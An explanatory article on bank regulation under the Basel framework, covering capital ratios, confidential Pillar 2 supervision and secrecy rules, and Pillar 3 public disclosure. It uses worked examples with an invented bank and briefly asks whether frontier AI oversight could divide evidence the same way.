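# Confidential supervision and public disclosure in the Basel framework, and whether frontier AI oversight should divide its evidence the same way

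## What are Pillar 2 and Pillar 3, and why does bank regulation have both?

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes and revises the Basel framework, a body of international standards for bank regulation. Since 2004 the framework has had three parts, called pillars. Pillar 1 sets minimum requirements that banks calculate by common rules. Under Pillar 2 a supervisor reviews each bank individually, mostly in confidence, and can order it to do more than the minimum. Under Pillar 3 banks publish standardised figures about their capital and risks so that investors and others can judge the banks.

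Much of what supervisors review, and much of what banks publish, concerns capital, a word that has a slightly odd meaning in banking.

### Capital and the CET1 ratio

A bank lends out money that it has mostly borrowed. Claudia Buch (2025) reports in *Reviewing the Pillar 2 requirement methodology* that the large European banks supervised by the European Central Bank (ECB) get 64% of their funding from deposits, 17% from bonds and 7% from capital. Deposits and bonds are debts that the bank has to repay. Capital is mostly the owners' money, which the bank doesn't have to repay by any set date. When a borrower defaults, the loss comes out of capital first, and depositors are safe as long as enough capital remains.

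Capital is a source of funding for a bank, though people often picture it as a pile of cash in reserve. Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013) warned against this picture in *Bank capital and liquidity*, explaining that a bank does not "hold" capital in the way it holds a bond. The Bank of England published their article, but its own explainer for the public, *What is capital?*, still describes making a bank "set aside" a percentage of its assets. In practice, a bank that needs more capital keeps profits it would otherwise have paid out in dividends and bonuses, or sells new shares. It can then lend the money.

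The highest-quality capital is common equity tier 1 (CET1). Under the Basel Committee's rules, it includes common shares, the premium investors paid for them, retained profits and disclosed reserves, after certain deductions.

How much CET1 a bank needs depends on what it has done with its funds, since a company with no credit rating is much more likely to default than a government with the highest rating. Regulators therefore compare CET1 with risk-weighted assets, which are the bank's exposures (loans, bonds and other claims), each multiplied by a percentage that reflects its risk. The example below uses an invented bank with €100 billion of assets and €6 billion of CET1. The weights come from the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, and the last line is an assumed amount for trading losses and for failures of systems or staff, which also count towards risk-weighted assets.

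| | Amount (€bn) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets (€bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of top-rated governments | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Owner-occupiers' home loans, at 60–80% of the home's value | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| Loans to companies without a credit rating | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Market and operational risk (assumed) | – | – | 5 |
| Total | 100 | | 50 |

The CET1 ratio is CET1 divided by risk-weighted assets, which here is 6 ÷ 50, or 12%. If the bank had lent the whole €100 billion to unrated companies, its risk-weighted assets would be €105 billion, and the same €6 billion of capital would give a ratio of 5.7%.

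The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets a minimum CET1 ratio of 4.5% and a minimum ratio of 8% for total capital, which includes some weaker kinds. Banks also need a buffer of additional CET1 worth 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, and a bank that uses any of this buffer faces limits on what it can pay out. If the invented bank writes off €3 billion of its company loans, its CET1 falls to €3 billion, its risk-weighted assets fall to €47 billion, and its CET1 ratio drops to 6.4%. Depositors have lost nothing and the bank is still above the minimum, but it is below the 7% needed to keep the full buffer, so the limits on payouts apply.

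These are minimums, and national authorities generally want more. For example, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judges that a CET1 ratio of around 11% is about right for the British banking system as a whole, according to the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus*.

### Who writes the standards, and what force they have

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Bankhaus Herstatt helped disrupt currency and banking markets. The Committee is based at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel and, according to its own history, now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions.

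The Basel Committee has no power over any bank. Its members make decisions by consensus, and under its *Charter* those decisions "do not have legal force". Members promise to write the standards into their own law on an agreed timetable, and they may set stricter rules. A bank in the EU has to meet the 8% ratio because a 2013 EU regulation requires it. The arrangement relies on mutual commitment, along with reviews in which members check each other's rules and the Committee publishes reports on progress.

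The Committee's standards have no legal force, but by 2004 more than 100 countries were thought to have adopted its first capital standard in some form, although only the Group of Ten had written it.

### From one ratio to three pillars

That first standard was the Basel Capital Accord of 1988. The Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s had made the Committee worry that the big international banks' capital ratios were falling while their risks were growing. Its members also wanted to stop differences between national rules from giving some countries' banks a competitive advantage. To address both problems, the Accord required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

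The Accord was simple on purpose, so that many countries could apply it. Banks sorted their exposures into a few broad classes, and every exposure in a class needed the same capital relative to its size. A loan to a very safe company counted the same as a loan to one close to failure, so a bank could have replaced all its safe corporate loans with risky ones without changing its reported capital ratio. In an account summarised by the Council on Foreign Relations, Daniel Tarullo also points to two developments behind the overhaul: American banks were increasingly packaging mortgages and other loans into securities, and the big global banks had developed much better internal methods for measuring risk.

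The Basel Committee published *Basel II* in June 2004, after nearly six years of consultation. *Basel II* kept the 8% minimum capital ratio but made the risk weights much finer, and it let banks use their own estimates of how risky their borrowers were, if their supervisors approved. Those estimates make the other two pillars hard to do without. They make the ratio more sensitive to risk, but also easier for a bank to get wrong or to inflate. Supervisors therefore have to check continually that a bank meets the conditions for using its own methods, and one of those conditions is that the bank publish the methods' main features. The Committee called it "critical" that supervisory review accompany the minimum ratio.

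More generally, Pillar 2 was needed because even a finer formula misses some risks. The standardised weights are applied to each loan separately, so the invented bank's ratio is 12% whether its €30 billion of company loans went to thousands of firms in every trade or only to shipping companies. A slump in shipping would barely affect the bank in the first case but could make it fail in the second. Buch lists other risks that Pillar 1 covers partly or not at all, including unexpected changes in interest rates, a weak business model and poor risk controls. Poor risk controls seem hard to express as a risk weight.

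According to the Basel Committee's *Four key principles*, the current text on Pillar 2, the common minimum capital requirement in Pillar 1 allows for uncertainties that affect banks in general, and Pillar 2 covers those specific to one bank. The minimum should give reasonable assurance of soundness for a bank with good controls, well-diversified risks and a business that Pillar 1 covers well. If a bank falls short of that description, a supervisor has to assess it individually and decide how much more capital it needs.

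Pillar 3 addresses a different problem, which is that outsiders know less about a bank than the bank does. An investor cannot inspect the bank's loan files, for example. The stated aim of the Basel Committee's *Disclosure requirements* is to reduce this "information asymmetry" by giving market participants the same key figures from every bank in a comparable form.

### What each audience can do

Under Pillar 2, supervisors may review a bank through on-site inspections, talks with management, regular reports from the bank and the work of its external auditors. If they are dissatisfied, the Basel Committee's text lists responses including closer monitoring, limits on dividends, a compulsory plan to restore capital, and an order to raise more capital immediately. According to the text, extra capital is not always a lasting solution. The bank may need better systems and controls, but these take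 time to put in place, and extra capital protects depositors in the meantime. Supervisors are not supposed to run the bank themselves.

The readers of a Pillar 3 report, whom the Committee lists as investors, analysts, financial customers and others, can do none of this. They can read what the bank publishes and then decide whether to buy, sell or lend. The Committee hopes their reactions will push banks towards prudence, and it calls this pressure market discipline. The pressure works through funding, because a bank has to replace its bonds as they fall due. If buyers see low capital or large risks in the published figures, they ask for a higher interest rate or stay away. Managers who expect this have a reason to keep the bank's capital up beforehand.

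In the press release that announced Basel II, the Bank for International Settlements (2004) said that market participants who understand a bank's activities and controls can tell prudent banks from imprudent ones, and reward or penalize them accordingly. The Committee "believes" this, but the press release gives no evidence for it. The Pillar 2 text gives the general idea some support, because the Committee observes there that most international banks seem to want high ratings from the rating agencies and are therefore likely to stay above the minimum voluntarily. This suggests that banks care what outsiders think of them, but it does not show that Pillar 3 reports shape those opinions.

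Market discipline also needs readers who could lose money, and most ordinary customers are protected. A British depositor can claim back up to £120,000 if a bank fails, so they have little reason to study its risk-weighted assets. The pressure has to come mainly from shareholders, bondholders and large depositors.

Readers also have to believe the figures. In the financial crisis of 2007–09, many of them stopped believing the risk-weighted ratios that banks reported, and the Committee's own studies found worrying variation in how banks calculated them. Pillar 3 dates from Basel II in 2004, and the Committee revised it in January 2015. The Basel Committee's *Pillar 3 disclosure requirements* (2017) then brought all its disclosure rules into one standard and added a "dashboard" of key figures. The Committee followed with a further update in December 2018.

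The two channels meet in a rule on risk weights for loans between banks. A lending bank that cannot rely on credit ratings has to grade the borrowing bank itself. For the top grade, which usually carries a weight of 40%, the borrower must meet its national supervisor's published minimums and buffers. The test leaves out requirements that the supervisor has imposed on that bank alone and has not made public. If the borrower's common buffers are neither published nor otherwise available from the borrower, it can get the second grade at best, which usually carries a weight of 75%. If the common minimums are missing, it goes into the bottom grade, at 150%. Like any other market participant, the lending bank is not expected to know what passed between the borrower and its supervisor, but the Committee did require a higher risk weight when the ordinary figures are unavailable.

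The case for having both pillars is that supervisors and investors can make up for each other's limits. A bondholder who suspects that a bank's controls are poor can sell, but has no way to check. A supervisor can examine the controls but may misjudge them or act too late, so it helps if people with their own money at stake are also watching. Whether either group does this well is an empirical question, but the official texts mostly assume that both do.

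Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also know much more about their systems than governments or the public do. This raises the question of whether the law should divide their evidence much as it divides banks' evidence, with some going in confidence to a body that can demand more and give orders, and some published in a standard form. If so, someone would have to decide which evidence goes where.

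## How does a supervisor set a bank's Pillar 2 requirement, and what keeps the findings secret?

Pillar 2 begins with the bank assessing itself and ends with a letter from its supervisor. The letter usually lists weaknesses the bank has to fix, and it may set an add-on, which is capital required of that bank alone above the common minimum. The Basel Committee sets out four principles for this process in chapter SRP20 of the framework. A bank should assess its own capital needs, and its supervisor should review that assessment, be able to require more than the minimum, and step in before capital falls too low. The chapter doesn't mention scores, and supervisors in Europe and the US have worked out much of the procedure themselves.

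### The bank's own assessment

Managers list the risks that matter to the bank, including those for which Pillar 1 requires little or no capital. They estimate how much capital the bank needs to cover these risks, set a target, and plan how to maintain it in a downturn. European supervisors call this the internal capital adequacy assessment process, or ICAAP. The board decides how much risk the bank is willing to run, and an independent reviewer, often an internal auditor, checks the process. The Committee expects banks to estimate even the risks they can't measure precisely, such as reputational and strategic risk.

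The result of a stress test depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose that all €30 billion of the invented bank's company loans went to shipping firms. Its managers run a stress test in which 5% of the loans default and the bank recovers half of the money, so it loses €0.75 billion. A supervisor who finds this too mild might assume that 10% default and that the bank recovers only 40%, which makes the loss €1.8 billion. To stay above its minimum after the slump, the bank would need to start with €1.05 billion more capital under the supervisor's assumptions than under its own. That difference is 2.1% of its risk-weighted assets, and it comes entirely from different guesses about default and recovery rates in a future downturn. This is why the Committee wants supervisors to go through each bank's analysis in detail.

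The Basel Committee gives supervisors much less choice about interest-rate risk than about most of Pillar 2. Banks lose money when interest rates move against the loans and deposits they mean to keep. The Committee's *Supervisory review process*, the full standard that includes SRP20, prescribes six interest-rate shocks for testing this risk. The Committee bases them on rate movements in each currency between 2000 and 2023 and keeps the basic shocks between one and five percentage points, though a national supervisor can be stricter.

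### The supervisor's review

In the euro area, a joint team from the ECB and the national supervisors monitors each large bank all year, and the ECB combines the work in an annual supervisory review and evaluation process. Besides inspections, interviews and regular reports, the team runs its own stress tests, which it can compare with the bank's.

The Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision*, a separate set of 29 standards for all banks, ask countries to give supervisors full access to a bank's board, staff and records, including records held by its suppliers. Supervisors should be able to request anything they believe is material to the bank's condition. They should also verify the figures banks report, using their own staff or outside experts, punish misreporting, and collect data from every bank on the same dates so that they can compare them. The principles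 also have supervisors require banks to report serious problems as soon as they know of them.

Under SRP20, supervisors should also ask whether the bank uses its own risk measures day to day, when it sets limits and judges how its businesses have performed. This should expose a bank that writes an excellent assessment for the supervisor and then ignores it.

### Scores, the letter and the add-on

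Supervisors usually condense the review into scores. The ECB scores a bank from 1 (best) to 4 on its business model, its governance and risk management, its risks to capital, and its risks to liquidity and funding, then gives an overall score on the same scale. US examiners grade capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 to 5, under a system known by the initials CAMELS.

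The Basel Committee expects supervisors to report their findings to a bank promptly, in writing or in meetings, and to put any demand for significant changes in a document addressed to the board. The ECB first sends the bank a draft decision, and the bank normally has two weeks to comment. A bank that objects to the final decision can go to the ECB's internal review board or to the EU courts.

In the EU the add-on consists of a binding Pillar 2 requirement (P2R) and Pillar 2 guidance (P2G), a further amount that the supervisor expects but doesn't strictly require. The ECB bases P2G mainly on stress tests. Banks have to meet at least 56.25% of the P2R with CET1 and can use weaker kinds of capital for the rest. If the invented bank received a P2R of 2%, it would need €1 billion of extra capital, including at least €0.56 billion of CET1.

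Some capital add-ons are only there to protect depositors while a bank repairs its controls. The Basel Committee says supervisors can remove these once they have seen the repairs work. Until then the bank sends progress reports. If it is slow to make the repairs, the supervisor can block acquisitions, restrict parts of the business, replace managers and, as a last resort, withdraw the licence.

### What the Basel text says about openness

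So far only the bank and its supervisor know the outcome, though the Basel framework's text on Pillar 2 doesn't order this secrecy. In paragraph SRP99.1, the Basel Committee acknowledges that supervision "is not an exact science" and that supervisors inevitably use discretion, so it asks them to be transparent and accountable. They should publish the criteria they use to review banks' capital assessments, and the factors they may consider if they set target ratios above the minimum. When they set a higher requirement for one bank, they should explain to that bank which of its risks led to the increase and what it has to do.

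Supervisors thus disclose their criteria to the public and the reasons for an add-on to the bank. The Committee doesn't say in SRP99.1 or in the four principles whether anyone else may learn the size of the add-on, and it doesn't tell supervisors to keep it secret. So countries can publish add-ons without departing from either text, and some do.

The Core Principles come closer to a secrecy rule, but mostly where supervisors exchange information with one another. A supervisor that receives confidential information from another should be able to refuse any demand for it, except from a court or a legislature. In practice, a country needs a secrecy law before others will share much with it. By contrast, the Committee encourages openness about sanctions. It wants a clear policy on whether supervisors publish them, but lets supervisors decide case by case.

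The actual prohibitions are in national and European law.

### Professional secrecy in the EU

Article 53 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, the 2013 law that governs bank supervision, imposes professional secrecy on everyone who works or has worked for a bank supervisor, and on auditors and experts acting for it. They may disclose confidential information only in summary or aggregate form, so that nobody can identify individual banks. The article makes an exception for criminal cases. It also allows disclosure in civil or commercial proceedings once a bank is bankrupt or in compulsory liquidation, except for information about third parties who tried to rescue the bank. Supervisors may also publish stress-test results.

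The duty falls on the supervisor's side. Article 53 doesn't forbid a bank to publish what its own supervisor has told it.

A June 2018 decision of the EU's Court of Justice suggests that not every page in a supervisor's file is confidential. Ewald Baumeister had lost money in Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment firm that turned out to be a fraud. He asked the German supervisor, BaFin, for its audit reports and correspondence about the firm, and BaFin refused. The Court held that information is confidential only if it is not already public and its disclosure is likely to harm the person who supplied it, a third party, or the proper working of supervision.

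The Court also held that business secrets at least five years old normally lose their protection, unless whoever relies on the secrecy shows that the information still matters commercially. This presumption doesn't cover material that is confidential for other reasons, such as a supervisor's methods.

In *Baumeister*, the Court interpreted a law on investment firms. That law's secrecy provision is worded much like Article 53, so the test presumably carries over to banks. The Court turned to Article 53 that September, in *Buccioni*. A customer of a failed Italian bank wanted documents from the Bank of Italy to help him decide whether to sue. The Court said that Article 53 could allow disclosure even though he had not yet started proceedings. He had to give precise and consistent reasons to think the documents were relevant, and the authority had to weigh his interest against the case for secrecy.

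### Confidential supervisory information in the US

American confidentiality rules go further because they also bind the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises other state-chartered banks and the companies that own banks. Each agency has its own disclosure rule.

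Under the OCC's current rule, as the OCC (2026) describes it, a bank needs permission before it shows its examination report or its correspondence with examiners to anyone except its own directors and staff, its lawyers and auditors, and some consultants. The rule treats the documents as the OCC's property and suggests that an unauthorised disclosure could be a crime. The FDIC has been stricter. According to its *Disclosure of Information* (2026), a bank needs prior approval in almost all circumstances, even for recipients whom the FDIC routinely approves.

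Supervisors share CAMELS ratings with a bank's managers and directors, but these rules keep them from depositors and investors. In 2005 the agencies reminded banks that the ratings are confidential, because insurers selling liability cover for directors had begun asking for them.

Members of the public can't get the findings from the agency either. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its Exemption 8 covers material contained in or related to examination reports on financial institutions. The agencies also rely on Exemption 5, which protects internal government documents. Exemption 8 covers a whole category of records, whereas the *Baumeister* test looks at the harm from disclosing particular information. A 2016 amendment narrowed this difference by generally requiring US agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record.

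In lawsuits, the agencies can invoke a bank examination privilege that protects their opinions and recommendations, though a court may override it. The law requires the agencies to publish their final enforcement orders. The American public can therefore learn that a regulator has formally ordered a bank to change its practices, but generally not whether examiners had privately criticized the bank for years beforehand.

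Secrecy covers the supervisor's findings and copies more than the underlying facts. In the OCC's example, the business plan on a bank's own computers is an ordinary business document, which the bank could show to anyone under the OCC's proposed definition, but the copy it hands to an examiner is confidential supervisory information. Simpson Thacher, a law firm that advises banks, doubts that this settles harder cases, such as internal documents in which a bank discusses its own regulatory problems (*FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information*, 2026).

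### How supervisors share findings with each other

Supervisors could not oversee an international bank if they never shared confidential information with each other. When a French bank owns a subsidiary in Brazil, for example, the ECB is responsible for the whole group and the Brazilian supervisor for the subsidiary, and each holds information the other needs.

The Core Principles describe how supervisors usually share confidential information across borders. A supervisor may pass it to a foreign counterpart after taking reasonable steps to establish that the counterpart will use it only for supervision and keep it confidential. The recipient can't pass it on without the sender's permission. If a court or legislature compels the recipient to disclose it, the recipient must promptly tell the sender what it has to release and why. The Basel Committee also expects the home supervisor of a large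 international banking group to set up a college, a standing body in which the group's supervisors exchange assessments under memoranda of understanding or confidentiality agreements.

The EU has written a version of this into law. Under Article 55 of the same directive, supervisors may agree to exchange information with a non-EU authority only if its secrecy rules are at least equivalent to those in Article 53. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, assesses foreign secrecy regimes for this purpose. Supervisors may pass on information from another member state only with that state's express agreement.

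American agencies can also share supervisory information abroad. The FDIC proposes to judge all such disclosures by one standard, "good cause". The factors include whether the disclosure serves a legitimate supervisory purpose, what the recipient intends to do with the information, and whether releasing it could threaten a bank or the financial system.

These gateways let more people see a finding, but they don't make it public. A foreign supervisor who receives one is under much the same restrictions as the supervisor who wrote it, and readers of a Pillar 3 report learn nothing from the exchange.

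### The 2026 proposals in the US

The American rules may soon loosen. The FDIC published a proposal on 30 June 2026, and the OCC published one on 5 August. Both would let banks share findings with certain outsiders without first asking permission. The agencies say the present rules hinder ordinary business. For instance, a bank negotiating a merger can't readily tell the other side what its examiners have found. The OCC also argues that its current rule gives too much weight to confidentiality and too little to holding the agency accountable, although it still believes that uncontrolled disclosure could cause bank runs and make banks less frank.

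| Who could see the findings | FDIC proposal | OCC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the same group | Yes, usually without a confidentiality agreement | Yes, without a confidentiality agreement |
| Service providers | With a confidentiality agreement | US companies only, with an agreement that accepts OCC oversight |
| Candidates for top jobs | Once they have a job offer | One candidate per post at a time, with the board's approval |
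| Possible merger partners | Other insured banks, normally up to three in five years | During good-faith negotiations, with a cap on numbers |
| Trade associations and non-profits | No provision, but the FDIC asks for views | For anonymised analysis or advocacy, in a collection of up to three months |
| The public, after 25 years | The bank may disclose, unless the FDIC objects | The OCC releases records on request, unless it has good cause not to |

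The two drafts differ in their details, some of which are unclear. The OCC's explanation of its cap on merger partners seems to let a bank inform three of them, while Simpson Thacher reads the limit as two. The OCC might even tighten its rule for lawyers and auditors, who can already see findings but would have to sign an agreement accepting the OCC's regulation and enforcement powers. Simpson Thacher expects this to make it harder for banks to hire them.

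Nearly all the new recipients have a business connection to the bank, and most would have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Investors and ordinary customers would gain little. The provision for trade associations could lead to some published statistics on how examiners behave, but the associations represent the banks and may well collect the figures that suit their members.

Only the 25-year provisions would open findings on named banks to everyone. Under the OCC's version, someone would have to file a Freedom of Information request, and the agency could still withhold a record if an exemption applied and it had good cause, such as personal data in the file. The FDIC's version would let the bank disclose the record, subject to privacy and trade-secret law. The OCC reasons that after 25 years most of the people involved have left and the criticisms no longer describe the bank. Both agencies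 asked whether 25 years is the right period. The Court of Justice presumes that business secrets are out of date after five years, but the comparison is rough because that presumption doesn't cover supervisors' methods.

Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule by early December 2026. Comments on the OCC's draft closed on 5 October, and the FDIC's *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026) moved its own deadline from 31 August to the same day. The two agencies finalised a different rule on 27 August. It directs examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limits how far back they can look, according to Sanneh (2026) in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. The rule changes what examiners are likely to find, but not who may read their findings.

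Secrecy rules also don't prevent theft. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had got into its email, including messages with highly sensitive information about the condition of banks. On 16 July 2026 the FDIC (2026) announced a joint statement with the Federal Reserve and the OCC on how they would handle such material. For example, examiners will read the most sensitive documents on the bank's premises instead of copying them to the agencies' computers. The agencies keep full access during an examination but hold less information afterwards that could be stolen.

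The regulators also promised to tell a bank about any material breach involving its confidential supervisory information within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents them. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, noted that this promise is in a memo that nobody can enforce. Banks must report their own serious breaches to the regulators within 36 hours, under a binding rule.

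## What must banks publish under Pillar 3, and who checks it?

Anyone can download a bank's Pillar 3 report from its website. The Basel Committee sets the contents in its disclosure standard, DIS, which it wrote for internationally active banks. Each bank reports on its whole group, including subsidiaries. Some countries are still updating their national versions of DIS. *RBI Updates Basel Pillar 3 Disclosure Framework for Banks*, by the news agency ANI (2026), reports that India's central bank issued revised rules on 30 July 2026 but left the templates on market risk, operational risk and leverage for later.

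### The parts of a report

A bank must publish its Pillar 3 report at the same time as its accounts for the period, either as a separate document or as a clearly identifiable part of the accounts. Some banks publish accounts only once a year but must still publish Pillar 3 figures every quarter. They have as long to publish each quarter's figures as they take to publish their annual accounts, for example five weeks. The bank or its supervisor must keep past reports online for as long as the supervisor decides.

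DIS contains 82 forms, according to the Basel Committee's consultation paper *Machine-readable Pillar 3 disclosure* (2025). Fifteen are for descriptions only, and the other 67 are for figures, often with an explanation. The Committee generally calls the descriptive forms tables and the others templates. In template OV1, for example, a bank breaks down its risk-weighted assets each quarter by type of risk. In table OVA, it describes once a year how much risk its board accepts, how information about risk reaches senior managers, and which parts of the business its stress tests cover. Other forms cover subjects from bankers' pay to cryptoassets, and some are half-yearly.

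Templates come in fixed and flexible formats. A fixed template has the same numbered rows for every bank. A bank can delete rows that don't apply to it or add sub-rows, but it may not renumber the rest, so row 5 of template KM1 is the CET1 ratio at every bank. With a flexible format, a bank can choose its own layout if it provides a similar level of detail. With either format, the Committee expects banks to comment on any significant change since the last report.

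### The key figures in KM1

KM1 is the "dashboard" that the Committee added in 2017. Every bank fills it in each quarter, with one column for the latest quarter and one for each of the four before it. The table below goes through the main rows for the invented bank with €6 billion of CET1 and €50 billion of risk-weighted assets. The bank also has €1.75 billion of weaker capital, €0.75 billion of which counts as tier 1. The liquidity and funding figures are invented too.

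| Rows | What the bank reports | Invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | CET1, tier 1 capital (CET1 plus the next-strongest kind) and total capital | €6bn, €6.75bn, €7.75bn |
| 4 | Risk-weighted assets | €50bn |
| 5–7 | The three amounts of capital as percentages of risk-weighted assets | 12%, 13.5%, 15.5% |
| 8–11 | Buffers above the minimum: the usual 2.5%, one that authorities can raise when lending grows too fast, one for systemically important banks, and the total | 2.5%, 0%, 0%, 2.5% |
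| 12 | CET1 left after the bank has met its minimum requirements | 7.5% |
| 13–14 | Total exposures without risk weights, and tier 1 capital as a percentage of them (the leverage ratio) | €100bn, 6.75% |
| 15–17 | Assets that the bank can quickly turn into cash, the cash it might lose in a 30-day crisis, and the ratio between them | €20bn, €16bn, 125% |
| 18–20 | Funding that is likely to stay for a year, the amount of such funding that the bank's assets call for, and the ratio between them | €72bn, €60bn, 120% |

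Row 12 depends on how much weaker capital the bank has. The minimum for total capital is 8%, and a bank without enough weaker capital must use CET1 to reach it. The invented bank has exactly enough, so it uses 4.5% and has 7.5% left. If it had no weaker capital, it would use 8% and report only 4%.

Several rows have lettered variants that show a ratio without some special treatment. Row 5b, for instance, gives the CET1 ratio before the output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its risk-weighted assets. In December 2018 the Basel Committee added templates in which banks that use such models show what their risk-weighted assets would be under the standardised method. Readers who distrust a bank's models can at least see how much the models change its risk-weighted assets.

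In the same document, the Committee worried about "window dressing", where a bank cuts back certain trades just before the quarter ends to publish a higher leverage ratio. The current KM1 makes this harder with extra leverage rows that use average values for securities financing (short-term lending against bonds and shares). Rows 15 and 16 are also averages of daily figures over the quarter.

The Basel version of KM1 has no row for a Pillar 2 add-on. Suppose the invented bank's supervisor sets a P2R of 2%. All of the bank's weaker capital already counts towards the 8% minimum, so the extra €1 billion has to come from CET1. The bank then has €1.5 billion of CET1 left after meeting the minimum, the add-on and the buffer. Someone who had only the Basel KM1 would calculate that it had €2.5 billion left.

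This looks deliberate, because the Committee's instructions for OV1 exclude Pillar 2 requirements. A bank may add rows to KM1 if it defines them, and national rules can require more than the Basel text. A separate template shows the distribution threshold, the capital ratio below which authorities restrict dividends and other payouts, but banks must publish it only where the national supervisor requires it.

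### Principles and controls

Under the Basel Committee's five guiding principles, Pillar 3 reports should be clear, comprehensive, meaningful to users, consistent over time and comparable across banks. In practice, a bank should define its terms, cover all its significant risks, leave out information of no use to readers, point out changes since the last report, and give enough detail for readers to compare it with banks in other countries.

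These aims partly conflict. The Committee also wants banks to be free to describe risk as their own managers think about it, but reports from two banks with different methods will then be hard to compare. The split between fixed and flexible formats looks like a compromise.

The third principle lets a bank skip all or part of a form that it thinks would be of no use to readers, for instance because the exposures are tiny. The bank must then explain why, describe the portfolios it has left out and give their total risk-weighted assets.

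A bank's board must approve a formal policy on Pillar 3 disclosure, and the bank describes the main points in its year-end report. Staff must review Pillar 3 information at least as carefully as the management's commentary in the financial report. This standard is lower than the one for the accounts, which external auditors audit, because they normally don't audit the commentary. The Committee's paragraphs on assurance don't mention external auditors.

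Finally, at least one senior officer, ideally a board member, must attest in writing that the bank prepared its disclosures under the agreed controls. The attestation covers only the process, so it can be true even if a figure is wrong. But it gives the officer a good reason to ask how staff arrived at the numbers.

### When a bank may withhold a figure

The Committee believes that DIS strikes the right balance between useful disclosure and the protection of confidential information. Paragraph DIS10.12, the explained omission rule, still lets a bank withhold a required item in exceptional cases, if publishing it would reveal the bank's position or breach its legal obligations by making proprietary or confidential information public. The bank must then publish something more general on the same subject, and state in its commentary that it has withheld the item and why.

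For example, a bank might be trying to sell a large derivative position. If a template would let other traders work out its size, they could move prices against the bank. The bank could instead publish a total for a wider group of positions and explain that it had combined them to protect a trade.

The bank decides for itself whether its case is exceptional. DIS10.12 doesn't define "exceptional" or require the bank to ask its supervisor first. However, readers can see that something is missing and may assume the bank is hiding bad news. The supervisor can also demand the withheld figure in confidence and judge whether the bank had a good reason to withhold it.

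The rule covers only items that DIS requires. The Basel KM1 has no row for the add-on, so under the Basel text a bank can leave it unpublished without explaining why.

### What the Committee took out in 2018

Banks that want to keep something private can also try to get the disclosure requirement removed from the standard. The Committee consulted on new disclosures in February 2018, and the final version in December was shorter in several places.

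One set of proposed forms concerned credit valuation adjustment (CVA), the amount a bank takes off the value of its derivatives because the other party might default. If the other party's finances get worse, the adjustment grows and the bank loses money, even if no default follows. The respondents, presumably mostly banks, complained that the forms were too detailed and that some of the contents were proprietary. The Basel Committee agreed to drop the items on a bank's strategies for managing CVA risk and on the nature of its systems for measuring and reporting that risk, because they might be proprietary.

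The Committee made other cuts to the CVA forms. It reduced one template to aggregate figures. It also removed a description of how banks carry out the standardised calculation, a commentary on the types of hedges they use, and a breakdown separating counterparties whose credit risk has a liquid market price from those for which the bank must use a proxy. It didn't say which of these it considered proprietary and which merely burdensome.

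The respondents also objected to a template on operational losses, which come from things like fraud, failed systems and lawsuits. Banks have to publish their total losses for each of the past ten years. The respondents feared that including information about legal reserves, the money a bank sets aside for lawsuits, could weaken the bank's position in court. This seems a fair worry, since a claimant who knew that the bank had reserved €200 million would be unlikely to settle for €50 million. The Committee kept the yearly totals but changed the instructions so that banks don't have to include confidential or proprietary information in the accompanying narrative, and it gave legal reserves as an example.

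Readers are less likely to notice these cuts than an omission under DIS10.12, which the bank must disclose and explain. After the Committee removed the commentary on hedges, no bank had to mention that it was missing. But the Committee gave its reasons publicly and its cuts apply to every bank, whereas under DIS10.12 each bank decides for itself whether an omission is justified.

### How supervisors check the reports

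Supervisors differ widely in how closely they check Pillar 3 reports. The European Banking Authority (EBA) examined six supervisors for the period from June 2023 to June 2025. Its *Peer Review on Pillar 3 Disclosures* (2026) gives each one separate marks for how well its manuals cover Pillar 3, its arrangements for supervising the reports, the assessments it carried out, and its follow-up with banks.

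| Supervisor | How it checks the reports | EBA's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Analysts go through every bank's report with a checklist and compare the figures with the bank's confidential returns | "Fully applied" on all four |
| Portugal | Staff check that each report is complete, then compare it with the returns; outside experts periodically assess the banks' processes | "Fully applied" on all four |
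| France | A supervisor and an analyst review each bank and compare the figures by hand | "Fully applied" on three, "largely applied" on one |
| ECB | Staff check the main ratios and a chosen subject once a year | "Fully applied" on one, "largely applied" on three |
| Poland | Supervisors make random checks at cooperative banks and occasional ones at commercial banks | "Partially applied" on all four |
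| Sweden | No regular checks | "Not applied" on three, "partially applied" on one |

The ECB's marks are slightly uncertain because the review's text and tables are inconsistent about which of the first two tests the ECB fully met. The marks rate the supervisors' procedures, so a low mark doesn't show that the banks' reports are inaccurate.

Sweden's supervisor told the EBA that breaches of Pillar 3 rules don't normally pose a significant risk to financial stability, so it spends its time on other things. It added that Swedish law already requires banks to include detailed capital information in their audited accounts. This argument is reasonable for capital, since an audit gives more assurance than DIS requires, but it is weaker for the rest of the Pillar 3 report. The supervisor did review seven banks' templates on environmental and social risks in 2024, but the EBA still wants it to keep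 a list of the banks that must publish and to develop tools for checking them regularly.

Until 2022, the ECB's teams had to check the templates line by line and update their checklists every year as the templates changed. The ECB decided that this work was out of proportion to the risk and cut back the checks. Its statisticians now pick templates whose figures should exactly match items in the banks' confidential returns, using an EBA tool that links the two. From 2023 to 2025, the ECB chose climate risk as the subject. When the figures don't match, the supervisory team sends the results to the bank, which has to say when it will correct the figures.

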